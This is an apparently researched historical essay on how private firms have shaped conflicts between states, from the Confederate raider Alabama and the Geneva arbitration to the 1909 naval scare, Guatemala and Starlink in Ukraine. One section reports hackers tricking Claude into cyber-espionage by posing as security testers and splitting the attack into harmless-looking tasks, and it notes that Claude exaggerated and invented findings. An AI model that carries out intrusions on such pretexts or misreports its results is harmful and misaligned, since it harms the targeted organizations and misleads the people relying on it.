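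Russell considered strengthening the law after the *Alabama* escaped, but in February 1863 he told Lyons that the cabinet saw no way to improve it. When the Commons debated the matter on 27 March, John Laird, a member of Parliament who had formerly headed the firm, said to cheers that he would rather be known as the builder of a dozen *Alabamas* than as a man who set class against class. That spring the government seized another suspected Confederate ship in Liverpool, the *Alexandra*, and lost in court. By Park's account, the court ruled that the Act prohibited fitting out and arming ships but not building them.

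By September the first ram was nearly ready. A French firm claimed to own both ships, supposedly for the ruler of Egypt, and Russell told Adams that he lacked the evidence to stop them. On 5 September Adams replied that if either ship sailed, he hardly needed to tell Russell "that this is war".

Many northerners believed that this note had forced Britain to back down. Two popular history blogs, Civil War Months' *A Suicidal Game* (2023) and Boat Against the Current's *This Day in Civil War History* (2008), say that the British had already made up their minds, and the dates support them. Russell had reversed his earlier decision and ordered the ships detained on 3 September, two days before Adams wrote threatening war, but had not yet told Adams. Seward's earlier warnings, which began in March, may still have influenced Russell.

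The government required Laird to explain where the ships were going and who owned them, which put the burden of proof on the builder. It seized both ships in October and later bought them for the Royal Navy, so it never had to argue the case before a court like the one that had freed the *Alexandra*.

War was probably unlikely that September, because the North was already fighting for its survival and Britain had the strongest navy in the world. But if the rams had sailed and sunk part of the blockading fleet, Lincoln would have found it very hard not to use his new licences. No other private sale in this dispute came so close to causing a war between the two countries. They had come closer in late 1861, when an American naval captain, also acting without orders, took two Confederate envoys off a British mail ship, the *Trent*.

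### From the treaty to the award

After the Civil War the United States demanded compensation for the ships it had lost to British-built raiders. Charles Sumner, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, also wanted Britain to give up Canada. On 8 May 1871 the American and British governments signed the Treaty of Washington, which sent the *Alabama* claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. The United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil each named one, and a majority would decide.

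The treaty also told the arbitrators which law to apply, in three rules about what a neutral government must do:

1. It must use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out, arming or equipping a ship in its territory if it has reasonable ground to believe that the ship will fight a country with which it is at peace. It must use the same diligence to prevent such a ship from leaving.
2. It must not let either side use its ports as a base for naval operations, or to renew military supplies or recruit men.
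3. It must use due diligence in its own waters, and over everyone within its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of the first two.

Britain denied that these rules had been international law in the 1860s, but it agreed to let the arbitrators judge it as if it had promised to follow the rules at the time. Both countries also promised to follow them in future.

The arbitration almost failed in June 1872. The United States had asked for the cost of the ships and cargoes and for "indirect" losses, such as higher insurance and the whole expense of a war that it said the raiders had prolonged after July 1863. Park puts this part of the claim at 2 billion dollars. Britain refused to submit its closing argument when it was due on 15 June. Four days later the arbitrators announced that they would not consider the indirect losses, and Britain rejoined the case.

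On 14 September 1872, the arbitrators voted four to one to order Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold, which Park estimates at about 330 million dollars today. Laird did not have to contribute. The United States received the money, £3,196,874, on 9 September 1873, according to a history of the peace movement on Project Runeberg.

### What due diligence required

Due diligence requires only reasonable care, so a neutral government can fail to stop a warship and still have done its duty. Britain relied on this in its written argument, printed in The Gazette, noting that none of the rules required a government to prevent the forbidden acts "under all circumstances". In its case, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the United States cited Britain's Act of 1819 as evidence that Britain had recognized these duties long before the war.

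The award, whose text is on Trans-Lex, held that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. A neutral therefore has to watch a yard building an armoured ram more closely than one building a collier. This is awkward for the neutral because its duty grows with the danger to others, whatever its own officials are able to do. The arbitrators also rejected the excuse that British law had been too weak, so a government is at fault if it lacks the legal power to stop a ship.

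On the *Alabama*, all five arbitrators found against Britain. They thought that it had ignored repeated American warnings, had given its detention order too late to carry out and had afterwards admitted the ship freely to colonial ports. Even Sir Alexander Cockburn, the British arbitrator, who refused to sign the award and attacked the American lawyers at enormous length, conceded that the authorities had not shown due diligence over this ship. (Park says that Cockburn had himself advised the prime minister in 1862 that she could leave.)

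The arbitrators also held Britain liable for the *Florida*, by four votes to one, but found it not at fault for several other vessels, including the *Georgia*. Another raider, the *Shenandoah*, had left London so well disguised as a merchant ship that they unanimously excused Britain for letting her go. A private buyer's deception, if good enough, could therefore protect the neutral government as well as the buyer. The arbitrators held Britain liable, by three votes to two, only for what the *Shenandoah* did after leaving Melbourne, where she had secretly recruited sailors.

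Britain paid for failing to prevent what private people did, but Laird's act was still not an act of the British state. Iran was later liable for the same kind of failure during the first days of the Tehran embassy seizure.

### Laws against private involvement in foreign wars

The United States had once been in Britain's position. In 1793 the French minister, Edmond-Charles Genêt, armed ships in American ports and recruited Americans to capture British merchant vessels. Britain complained, and Congress passed the Neutrality Act of 1794. The act made it a crime, on American soil, to enlist for a foreign state, or to fit out and arm a ship or launch a military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. In 1838, when Americans were helping a rebellion in Canada, Congress went further and let officials seize ships and supplies on suspicion, before guilt was decided. That law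 lasted only two years, but it gave officials the power that Russell lacked in 1862.

Parliament created a similar power in the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, passed a few weeks after France and Prussia went to war. The Act prohibited building a ship, or agreeing to build one, if the builder had reasonable cause to believe that a foreign state would use it in a war against a country friendly to Britain. If the ship went to a state at war, the builder had to prove that he had not known of its intended use. A minister could detain a ship on reasonable suspicion. Bulloch's scheme of separating the hull from the guns would have failed under this Act.

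In June 1871, according to Hansard, Sir Roundell Palmer asked the government to confirm that the treaty's second rule concerned supplies for warships and did not cover weapons sold abroad in the normal course of trade. A 1907 treaty on neutrality at sea settled the point by stating that a neutral state need not stop its merchants from exporting arms, although it must use the means at its disposal to prevent anyone from fitting out a warship. The ship clauses of these laws also do not cover a firm that publishes information about a war it is not part of, as the AI company MizarVision did during the Iran war.

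### The yard or the government

Laird was replaceable as a builder of raiders. The *Florida* came from another Liverpool yard and the *Shenandoah* from Scotland, and the Confederacy obtained about two dozen vessels in total. If Laird had refused the order for the *Alabama*, Bulloch would probably have found another builder, perhaps a few months later. Laird was harder to replace for the rams, which needed armour and specialized design, but in early 1863 a Confederate envoy in Paris had semi-official assurances that French yards could build and arm warships for the South.

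The government's slowness mattered more. Laird built all three ships for the same customer in the same war. The ship that escaped led to ten years of claims, while the two rams that the government stopped cost it only their purchase price. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1863 the *Alabama* had shown what such a ship could do and the North had begun to look like the winner. But Russell stopped the rams under the same statute that he had thought too weak the year before. Most of the delay in 1862 came from waiting for proof that only the suspects had, though the buyers' deceptions explain part of it and Harding's illness a few days.

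The British government's position therefore fell between forbidding the sale and tolerating it. The government had banned arming ships for either side, but the courts would not extend the ban to building them, and ministers did not try very hard to stop such sales until the second case. Park writes that Britain sold ships to the Confederacy, which makes a private trade sound like state policy. Russell wrote that he owed "a grudge to the Liverpool people" over the *Alabama*.

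Several things let the two countries settle. Neither government had wanted the *Alabama* to cause a war, and the ship had sunk seven years before the 1871 settlement. The losses were mostly ships and cargoes, which arbitrators could price. Britain could not easily defend Canada's long border against an American invasion. It had also noticed that its own interpretation of neutrality put it at risk. As early as 1863, Lyons reported American newspapers' suggestion that Mexico, if it had the money, could order ships in British ports to raid French trade. A future enemy could likewise buy a dozen ships like the *Alabama* from American yards and attack Britain's enormous merchant fleet. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, Britain could imagine Prussia as that enemy.

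## Firms that told governments of a threat: Britain 1909, Guatemala 1954, and AI laboratories today

A firm with no army and no customer at war can still affect relations between states by telling its own government that another country is dangerous. Some firms gain when their government is alarmed, because it then buys more of their products or protects their property abroad. Others can see things that officials cannot, such as the inside of a foreign factory or the records of who has been using a computer service. Often the same firm has both the information and something to gain, so a minister who wants to check its warning must ask someone with a financial interest in the answer.

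A firm that warns a government about a foreign state triggers a conflict only if the warning changes the government's decision, because the foreign state reacts to what the government does. A true warning can change that decision as easily as a false one.

### Mulliner and the German battleships

Before the First World War, British governments tried to keep more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. H. H. Mulliner had a commercial interest in that policy because he managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy naval guns and their mountings. Three shipbuilders owned the firm, including Cammell Laird, the successor to the yard that built the *Alabama*. The navy's orders were going to two larger firms, Vickers and Armstrong. In July 1909 an MP complained, in a question printed in Hansard, that Coventry had no orders for heavy mountings and that much of its plant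 was idle.

In May 1906 Mulliner told the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, that the German arms maker Krupp was greatly enlarging its works at Essen. He said the new machinery could only be for making more heavy guns and mountings. The gun turrets of a dreadnought, the new type of large battleship, took longer to make than the hull. Germany already had good shipyards, so if Krupp could supply the turrets, Germany might build dreadnoughts as fast as Britain.

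British officials were alarmed to learn in the autumn of 1908 that German yards had been promised battleship contracts months ahead of the official timetable. The ships might therefore be finished early, so the Admiralty raised its forecast of the German fleet.

| Source of the figure | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
| --- | --- |
| British assumption before the scare | 13 at most |
| Assurance from Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister | 13 |
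| Admiralty calculation, early 1909 | 17 |
| Admiralty's figure if Germany kept up the pace | 21 |
| Arthur Balfour, leader of the opposition | 25 |
| Actually built | 10 (9 in one account) |

Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts by then. The Sea Lords, the admirals who ran the navy, made it known that they would resign if ministers ignored them. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". The government had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. In March 1909 it announced four more, and said another four would follow if the fears proved justified. The opposition's slogan, "We want eight and we won't wait", spread to the music halls, and on 26 July the Commons approved the second four by 290 votes to 98.

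Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, the peace campaigners' account that gave the lower count of German ships, gives Mulliner a large part in this. He had lobbied for three years when the prime minister received him in Downing Street on 3 March 1909. Ten days later the government published naval estimates £2.8 million higher than before. Mulliner also claimed a large part in a letter that the Gisborne Times (1909) summarized that December, saying that interviews in February had led ministers to accept the conclusions he had sent in 1906.

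Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, examined the Admiralty's papers and found that Mulliner played a much smaller role. The navy had known since 1905 that Krupp was expanding. The Controller of the Navy wrote of Mulliner's first letter that he would like confirmation "from an unprejudiced source". When Mulliner sent more news in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence remarked that it only confirmed what he was already hearing. The dates also suggest that Mulliner had little influence. The Sea Lords signed their statement about the German programme on 15 January 1909, weeks before his interviews, and he began writing to *The Times* in August, after Parliament had voted.

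The Admiralty did rely on another arms maker, Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at Vickers. In late February 1909 he went to Germany on the navy's behalf. A Hamburg yard let him into its commercial half, from which he could see that it had laid down no extra warships but was collecting material for one. The Schichau yard at Danzig turned him away, so he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw a battleship's keel on a slip that a small cruiser had just left, although the contract was not due until 1 April. He also reported that Krupp was buying about as much nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for six months as all the main British arms firms together used in a year.

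Vickers stood to profit from a scare at least as much as Coventry did. But the Admiralty had sent Dawson to check reports from its own naval attaché in Berlin, so Vickers was responding to a government request.

The central report was also true. At the end of March Tirpitz admitted that he had promised two contracts early, though he said he did so only to get a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly concluded that the ships would be finished early. British visitors had seen superb factories and assumed that German yards could build quickly. As Seligmann shows, the yards still took 36 to 40 months to finish a large ship, partly because armour plate arrived late, and neither of the two ships entered service ahead of time.

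Britain would very probably have ordered the eight dreadnoughts without Mulliner. He may have done more damage afterwards, when his name came to stand for British bad faith. Arming All Sides reports that Tirpitz called Winston Churchill's 1912 proposal for a year's pause in shipbuilding "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". Lord Noel-Baker told Parliament in 1979 that politicians of Mulliner's day had all thought he helped to cause the First World War, but Noel-Baker was speaking seventy years later, to warn against scares about Soviet weapons. The 1909 scare made the naval race more expensive and both sides more suspicious, but it did not determine when war came. The war began five years later, out of a crisis in the Balkans.

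### What the Nye Committee found

By the 1930s many Americans believed that arms makers and bankers had drawn the United States into the First World War. In 1934 the Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate the arms industry. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 people, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, whose company had sold explosives to the Allies.

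The committee established that American firms had bribed foreign officials to win orders, lobbied against arms embargoes and sold to both sides of the same dispute. It also found that Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, had divided up foreign markets with Vickers, and it documented very large wartime profits.

The committee did not find a conspiracy to take the country into war. It conceded in its report that the evidence did not show arms makers alone starting wars, but added that wars seldom have a single cause and that leaving self-interested firms free to frighten governments was a danger to peace. The committee had no way to measure how much influence the firms had, and a firm that lobbied before a war and profited from it may still have had no effect on events.

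The Senate stopped funding the hearings early in 1936, after Nye accused the late President Wilson of misleading Congress about the Allies' secret treaties. By then the hearings had strengthened support for the Neutrality Acts. Congress had passed the first of these in 1935, acting on the suspicion without waiting for proof, and banned American arms sales to countries at war.

### United Fruit and the coup in Guatemala

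United Fruit, an American banana company, was the largest landowner in Guatemala and controlled its main railway. In June 1952, the government of President Jacobo Árbenz passed a land reform that let the state take uncultivated land from large estates. The state paid owners in bonds, at the value they had declared for tax. United Fruit had declared a low value and left most of its land unplanted, which it said was a reserve against banana disease. The government took roughly 400,000 acres. It offered about $600,000 for the first large tract, and the US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

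The company campaigned hard in the United States. It hired Thomas Corcoran, a well-connected Washington lobbyist, and Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, who took American journalists to Guatemala at the company's expense and gave editors material about communism there. The company also had connections in government. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) describes Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), as a former member of the company's board. Thomas Cabot ran the company and, at a different time, held a senior State Department post. His brother oversaw the department's Latin American affairs during much of the planning for a coup.

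In August 1952 the CIA approved a plan to overthrow Árbenz, but stopped it in October. It approved a second plan in December 1953. In June 1954 a small rebel force that the CIA had trained and armed, led by Carlos Castillo Armas, crossed into Guatemala with air support and extensive radio propaganda. The army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned within days. Castillo Armas took power after several interim governments and eventually returned United Fruit's land.

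The American government planned, paid for and concealed the 1954 coup in Guatemala. Private actors' only role was to persuade the government to act, and historians disagree about how much persuasion it needed.

In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer gave United Fruit a large part in the coup, arguing that its lobbyists and publicists persuaded Washington to see a land reform as a communist takeover. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), argued that American officials would have acted anyway. Árbenz was close to Guatemala's communists, who had helped to draft the reform, and the embassy could see this without the company's help. José Manuel Fortuny, who led the communist party, later said that the Americans would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas. The Justice Department also sued United Fruit as a monopoly within days of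 Árbenz's fall, which would be surprising if Washington had acted for the company's benefit.

Dube and colleagues compiled a list of 22 covert operations that allows a rough check. Eight of the operations aimed at a coup. Six of those were against governments that had nationalized foreign companies' property, and the other two concerned Albania and Tibet, where no such property was at stake by the list's coding. So the CIA was willing to act against communists even where no American company had property to recover. But left-wing governments tended to nationalize property, so Washington's economic and ideological motives usually applied to the same governments, and eight cases are too few to separate them.

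Gleijeses probably has the stronger argument about 1954. The company may still have mattered earlier by bringing a small country to busy officials' attention, which would have left little trace in their files.

### Share prices after secret coup decisions

Dube and colleagues examined whether companies gained from such operations and whether anyone traded on secret knowledge of them. They studied Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. In each country, the CIA had tried to change the regime, the government had seized property from a publicly traded company, and the planning documents are now public. From official timelines they identified 22 secret decisions, such as a president approving or cancelling a coup, and then checked how the companies' share prices moved in the following days.

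The method is an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return one would expect from movements in the wider market. In simplified form the equation is

R = Xβ + γE + ε

R is a company's share return on a given day. X is a set of four market-wide factors, and β is how strongly the share normally follows them. E is the company's exposure, the value of its seized property divided by its total market value. It is included only in the days just after a secret decision. The researchers estimate γ, the extra daily return for a company that had lost everything, and multiply it by the number of days. ε is the part of the return that the other terms do not explain.

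The extra return for a fully nationalized company averaged 9.4 percent over four days, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and 13.4 percent over sixteen days. In Guatemala the four-day figure was 16.5 percent, but United Fruit had only 14.8 percent of its value at stake there, so its shares rose by about 2.4 percent. Affected companies' shares fell when officials secretly called off a coup.

Several checks make a coincidence unlikely. When the researchers moved the dates by five to forty days in either direction, the effect vanished. Similar companies with nothing at stake showed no rise. Of the 22 decisions, 18 produced a return above the median for an earlier, quiet period. Only Cuba showed no effect, perhaps because newspapers were already writing about the planned invasion.

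In the four countries where the coup succeeded, about three quarters of the estimated gain came from the secret decisions and the rest from the coup itself. In Guatemala, the secret decisions accounted for two thirds. Measuring only the gain on the day the regime changed would therefore badly underestimate what the coup was worth to the company.

The results cannot settle the argument about Guatemala. A company's shares would rise after a coup that benefited it even if the government had ordered the coup for its own reasons. Dube and colleagues acknowledge that they can neither identify the traders nor tell whether financial interests drove American policy. Every case in the sample involved seized property, so there is no comparison with coups in which no company stood to gain. The leak they found also ran from government to market, while a firm that frightens a government sends information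 the other way, which share prices do not measure. The study does establish that companies in United Fruit's position had a motive to persuade officials, since they had a lot to gain.

### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

AI developers know who has been using their systems and for what, and governments mostly do not. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic used that knowledge to publicly accuse a Chinese state-sponsored group of espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group, which the company labelled GTG-1002, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

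The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, and it claimed to have passwords that did not work.

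Anthropic gave reasonable evidence of how the attack worked, including rates of several operations per second that no human could have sustained, but almost none of who was behind it. The group mostly used open-source tools that anyone can download, so the tools are a poor guide to nationality. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, noted that Anthropic claimed "high confidence" but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or name any of the targets. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought the attack was not fully automated, because people still controlled key elements.

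"State-sponsored" is also a loose term. It could refer to ministry employees, a contractor following instructions, or a gang that a ministry pays but does not direct, and the intrusions would legally count as China's acts in only some of these cases.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded the next day. He said that he was not familiar with the report, condemned "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. No further public reaction from Beijing is known, and governments rarely fight over spying, though they do it constantly.

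The warning was useful even if outsiders could not check the attribution. Within about ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, told the victims and passed information to the authorities, and it could see how the attackers were using Claude, which no government could have seen. The report also embarrassed the company, since its own product had done the hacking. But it urged security teams to adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and a spy service's choice of Claude is a kind of endorsement. These commercial interests don't make the attribution wrong, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for it, which the Admiralty once declined to do with Mulliner.

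These accusations can also involve third countries. In August 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. The Vietnamese government then had to decide how to respond to a San Francisco company's accusation against a neighbouring country.

### The race with China

American developers warn more broadly that Chinese firms are close behind them and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slowing AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should keep that lead "as large as possible". The usual proposals for doing so are tighter controls on chip exports and a stop to distillation,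 which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers.

American AI companies accused Chinese developers of distillation, and within a few months the US government did too. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Senate testimony that April, the policy researcher Toner (2026) cited OpenAI's letter and reports by Google and Anthropic. The same week, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*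 (2026), Anthropic pressed for tighter export controls, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese rivals to close the gap.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies it accused of copying: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". That would mean Beijing tolerated a private act rather than ordered it.

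China rejected all of the claims. Its commerce ministry called them groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that Chinese AI was the product of self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The foreign ministry objected again after Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and state media attacked his motives. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) calls his claims hostile and groundless.

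There is a fair case that the developers are right. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers and worries about AI risks, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. That gap is surprisingly small given that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, and copying would help to explain why. If Anthropic's most capable hacking model is a security problem, a Chinese equivalent within months would be one too. In addition, only the developers could have noticed 24,000 false accounts on their own servers.

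The commercial motive is just as clear. Most Chinese developers give their best models away, and a customer who downloads one for free does not pay OpenAI or Anthropic. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai points out that the distillation announcement also served as an argument for the chip controls, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, normally fierce rivals, had reportedly begun sharing information to hold back Chinese competitors. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further, describing the Chinese threat as a performance that helps executives and officials justify data centres most Americans do not want near them. However, that piece is mainly about motive and contains little argument against the measurements. Amodei's position is also hard to explain by commercial motive alone, since he was asking for a slowdown that would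 hurt his own company.

Qian's criticism is harder to answer. She accepts that Chinese models have lagged throughout the past year, and asks why Washington keeps hearing that China is about to catch up. She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The British in 1909 had a formula for how many battleships they needed. Without a similar target for AI, officials can use warnings about China to justify more restrictions however far ahead the United States already is.

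The developers' report of false accounts therefore deserves more trust than their warning that China will overtake the United States if it is not stopped. Company servers hold records of the accounts, and an intelligence agency could inspect them. The warning is a forecast, and in 1909 people with accurate reports from German shipyards got their forecast badly wrong. They counted the ships Germany could start and overlooked what slowed construction. A forecast about Chinese AI could most obviously make the same mistake by overlooking the shortage of chips.

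American policy also probably does not depend on the companies' warnings. Washington was accusing China of stealing technology long before these firms existed, and DeepSeek's cheap and capable model of January 2025 alarmed people without any warning from Anthropic. The White House named its own AI plan "Winning the Race". The developers have supplied detail, and probably some urgency, to officials who already agreed with them. The danger would be greater if officials believed that a rival was months from a decisive advantage, because that belief is the usual ground for a preventive attack. So far the quarrel has produced advisories and denials. Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in May, weeks after the White House made its accusation, and Xi came to Washington after the agencies issued theirs.

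## Starlink in Ukraine: a company decides where a military service works

A firm that runs an army's communications can change the fighting within minutes and from another continent, while a firm that warns its government about a rival has to wait for officials to act. Since February 2022 Ukraine's forces have relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service from the American company SpaceX. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused to extend the service for one Ukrainian attack, and Ukraine has since faced other limits on its use. Russia had already invaded, so these limits could not start the war, but they could make it more or less violent. In the latest case it is still unclear whether Musk or the American government made the decision.

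### How SpaceX can limit the service

A Starlink customer needs a terminal, a small antenna that exchanges signals with satellites and gives nearby phones and computers a WiFi connection. The satellites fly in low orbits, so the delay is short enough for live video and steering a drone. SpaceX has launched about 11,000 of them since 2019, according to the Czech news report *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* from ČT24.

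SpaceX can restrict the service remotely. Geofencing blocks service within a chosen area, which is simple but cuts off everyone there, whichever side of the war they are on. A whitelist lets only registered terminals connect. A speed limit disconnects any terminal that moves too fast, which can stop a fast drone from finishing its mission without affecting soldiers in a trench.

### How Ukraine's army came to depend on it

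The invasion caused widespread internet blackouts. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked Musk for help on Twitter, and Musk replied within twelve hours that Starlink was on. The Belfer Center's *Starlink and the Russia-Ukraine War* says that the first terminals arrived two days later, and that by May 2022 more than 150,000 Ukrainians were using it every day. Hospitals and schools used it, as did soldiers.

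By September 2023 Ukraine had about 42,000 terminals. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes describes army commanders watching live video from several drones on one screen and correcting artillery fire much faster than they could by radio. One soldier said that without Starlink, men would sometimes have to leave their trenches to pass on messages, and more of them would die. A deputy battalion commander thought that losing it "wouldn't be the end of the world" but would significantly worsen his side's position.

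According to SpaceX figures cited by the Belfer Center, the United States, Poland and other donors paid for about 85 percent of Ukraine's Starlink terminals and 30 percent of the connectivity. The Belfer Center concludes that SpaceX was not bearing most of the cost, though that depends on how expensive the connectivity was. In September 2022, SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, which it estimated at more than $120 million for the rest of the year and almost $400 million for the following twelve months. Musk then said publicly that he would keep funding the service.

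### The request for coverage near Crimea

That same September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones, which are small unmanned boats packed with explosives. Their operators needed Starlink to steer them. They also needed it to watch the video that lets them tell ships apart, according to a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

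The first published account came a year later in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. As summarized in *Ukrainian official slams Elon Musk for ‘committing evil and encouraging evil’* (Pringle, 2023), Isaacson wrote that the drones were already approaching the fleet when Musk had the coverage shut down, and that they "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly". Musk replied that SpaceX had not deactivated anything, because coverage in those areas had never been active. He said he had refused an emergency request from "government authorities" to switch on coverage all the way to Sevastopol. Isaacson then withdrew his version. According to the correction in Stars and Stripes, he now says that Musk had never enabled the service within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast and turned down a Ukrainian request to do so.

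Both men now agree that Starlink did not cover the approaches to Sevastopol, that Ukraine asked for coverage in order to attack, and that Musk refused. Other details remain unclear from the public accounts, including how far the drones had got when the request arrived, what American officials said to Musk, and how many ships the drones could have sunk. Musk claimed that the aim was to sink "most of the Russian fleet at anchor", but whether the drones could have done so was never tested.

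Joshua Stein, writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, argues that it makes no difference whether Musk shut the service off or never enabled it, because the drones failed either way. But the correction matters for judging Musk, because declining to extend a service is much less serious than cutting it off during an attack that relies on it.

Musk said he refused in order to avoid escalation. If he had agreed, he wrote, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (Copp, 2023) reports that he feared Russia would respond with a nuclear attack.

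American sanctions law already restricted what SpaceX could do in Crimea. An executive order of December 2014 forbade American companies to supply goods, services or technology there without government permission. It had exceptions for some ordinary communications, but guiding explosive boats into a harbour is hard to fit under any of them. SpaceX would therefore probably have needed the American government's approval as well as Musk's consent. Musk could have asked for that approval, and the government could have offered it. The law made it easier for him to refuse, though nobody ordered him to.

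### The limits on drones in February 2023

In February 2023 SpaceX said it would restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink for offensive purposes, including the control of drones. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said the service "was never intended to be weaponized". She admitted that the company had not thought about offensive use when it sent the first terminals, but said it had learned quickly. By then Ukraine had been using Starlink in attacks for nearly a year.

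*Elon Musk insists he's restricting Ukraine's access to Starlink* (Hetzner, 2023) links the decision to Ukrainian strikes in early December on two targets hundreds of miles inside Russia. Musk wrote that SpaceX would not enable an escalation "that may lead to WW3". He also had a business to protect, because Russia had threatened to shoot down Starlink satellites as legitimate military targets.

Ukrainian soldiers could still use Starlink for many military purposes under the limits. In September 2023 Washington Post reporters watched a three-man team in the Luhansk region receive enemy positions in a group chat over Starlink and then drop grenades on those positions from drones. A company can stop a terminal from working on a moving aircraft, but it would have much more trouble stopping soldiers from typing a target's coordinates, and the same message may help them both defend one village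 and attack the next.

### The reported shutdown during the Kherson counter-offensive

In July 2025 Reuters reported a decision that, if the report is right, was more drastic than the Crimea refusal, because troops were already using the service. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people familiar with the order said that in the autumn of 2022 Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, where Ukrainian forces were trying to surround Russian troops. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* dates the order to late September and identifies the engineer as Michael Nicolls, who reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this." His staff switched off at least a hundred terminals, and RBC-Ukraine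 adds that parts of the Donetsk region probably lost service too. Drones and artillery units lost their connections, and the encirclement failed.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Reuters investigation and its unnamed sources, so their coverage does not confirm it. If the report is true, then within weeks of the Crimea refusal Musk withdrew a working service from an army in the middle of an operation.

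The shutdown probably did not decide the campaign. According to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*, Ukraine began the counter-offensive on 29 August and by 11 November, about six weeks after the shutdown, had retaken Kherson city and everything else in the region west of the Dnipro river. But the shutdown may have let the Russian troops at Beryslav escape to fight elsewhere, and Ukrainian soldiers may have died because they could not see or call for help.

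### The Pentagon contract

When Musk refused the Crimea request, he had no military contract that could have obliged him to agree. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, but kept the terms and cost secret. That September, Frank Kendall, the secretary of the US Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in a war. Without them, he said, such systems were a peacetime convenience that the military could not rely on in wartime.

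A contract settles the matter only if it specifies who may reduce the service and for what reasons. Ukraine also depended on an agreement between a company and a foreign government, either of which might change its mind. Ukraine was apparently not a party to that agreement.

### Blocking Russian terminals

Russian troops also used Starlink. American sanctions barred SpaceX from selling to Russia, but Russian units got terminals on the black market, and Russia mounted some on attack drones. A drone with a satellite link is harder to stop because Ukraine's defences work partly by jamming radio and GPS signals.

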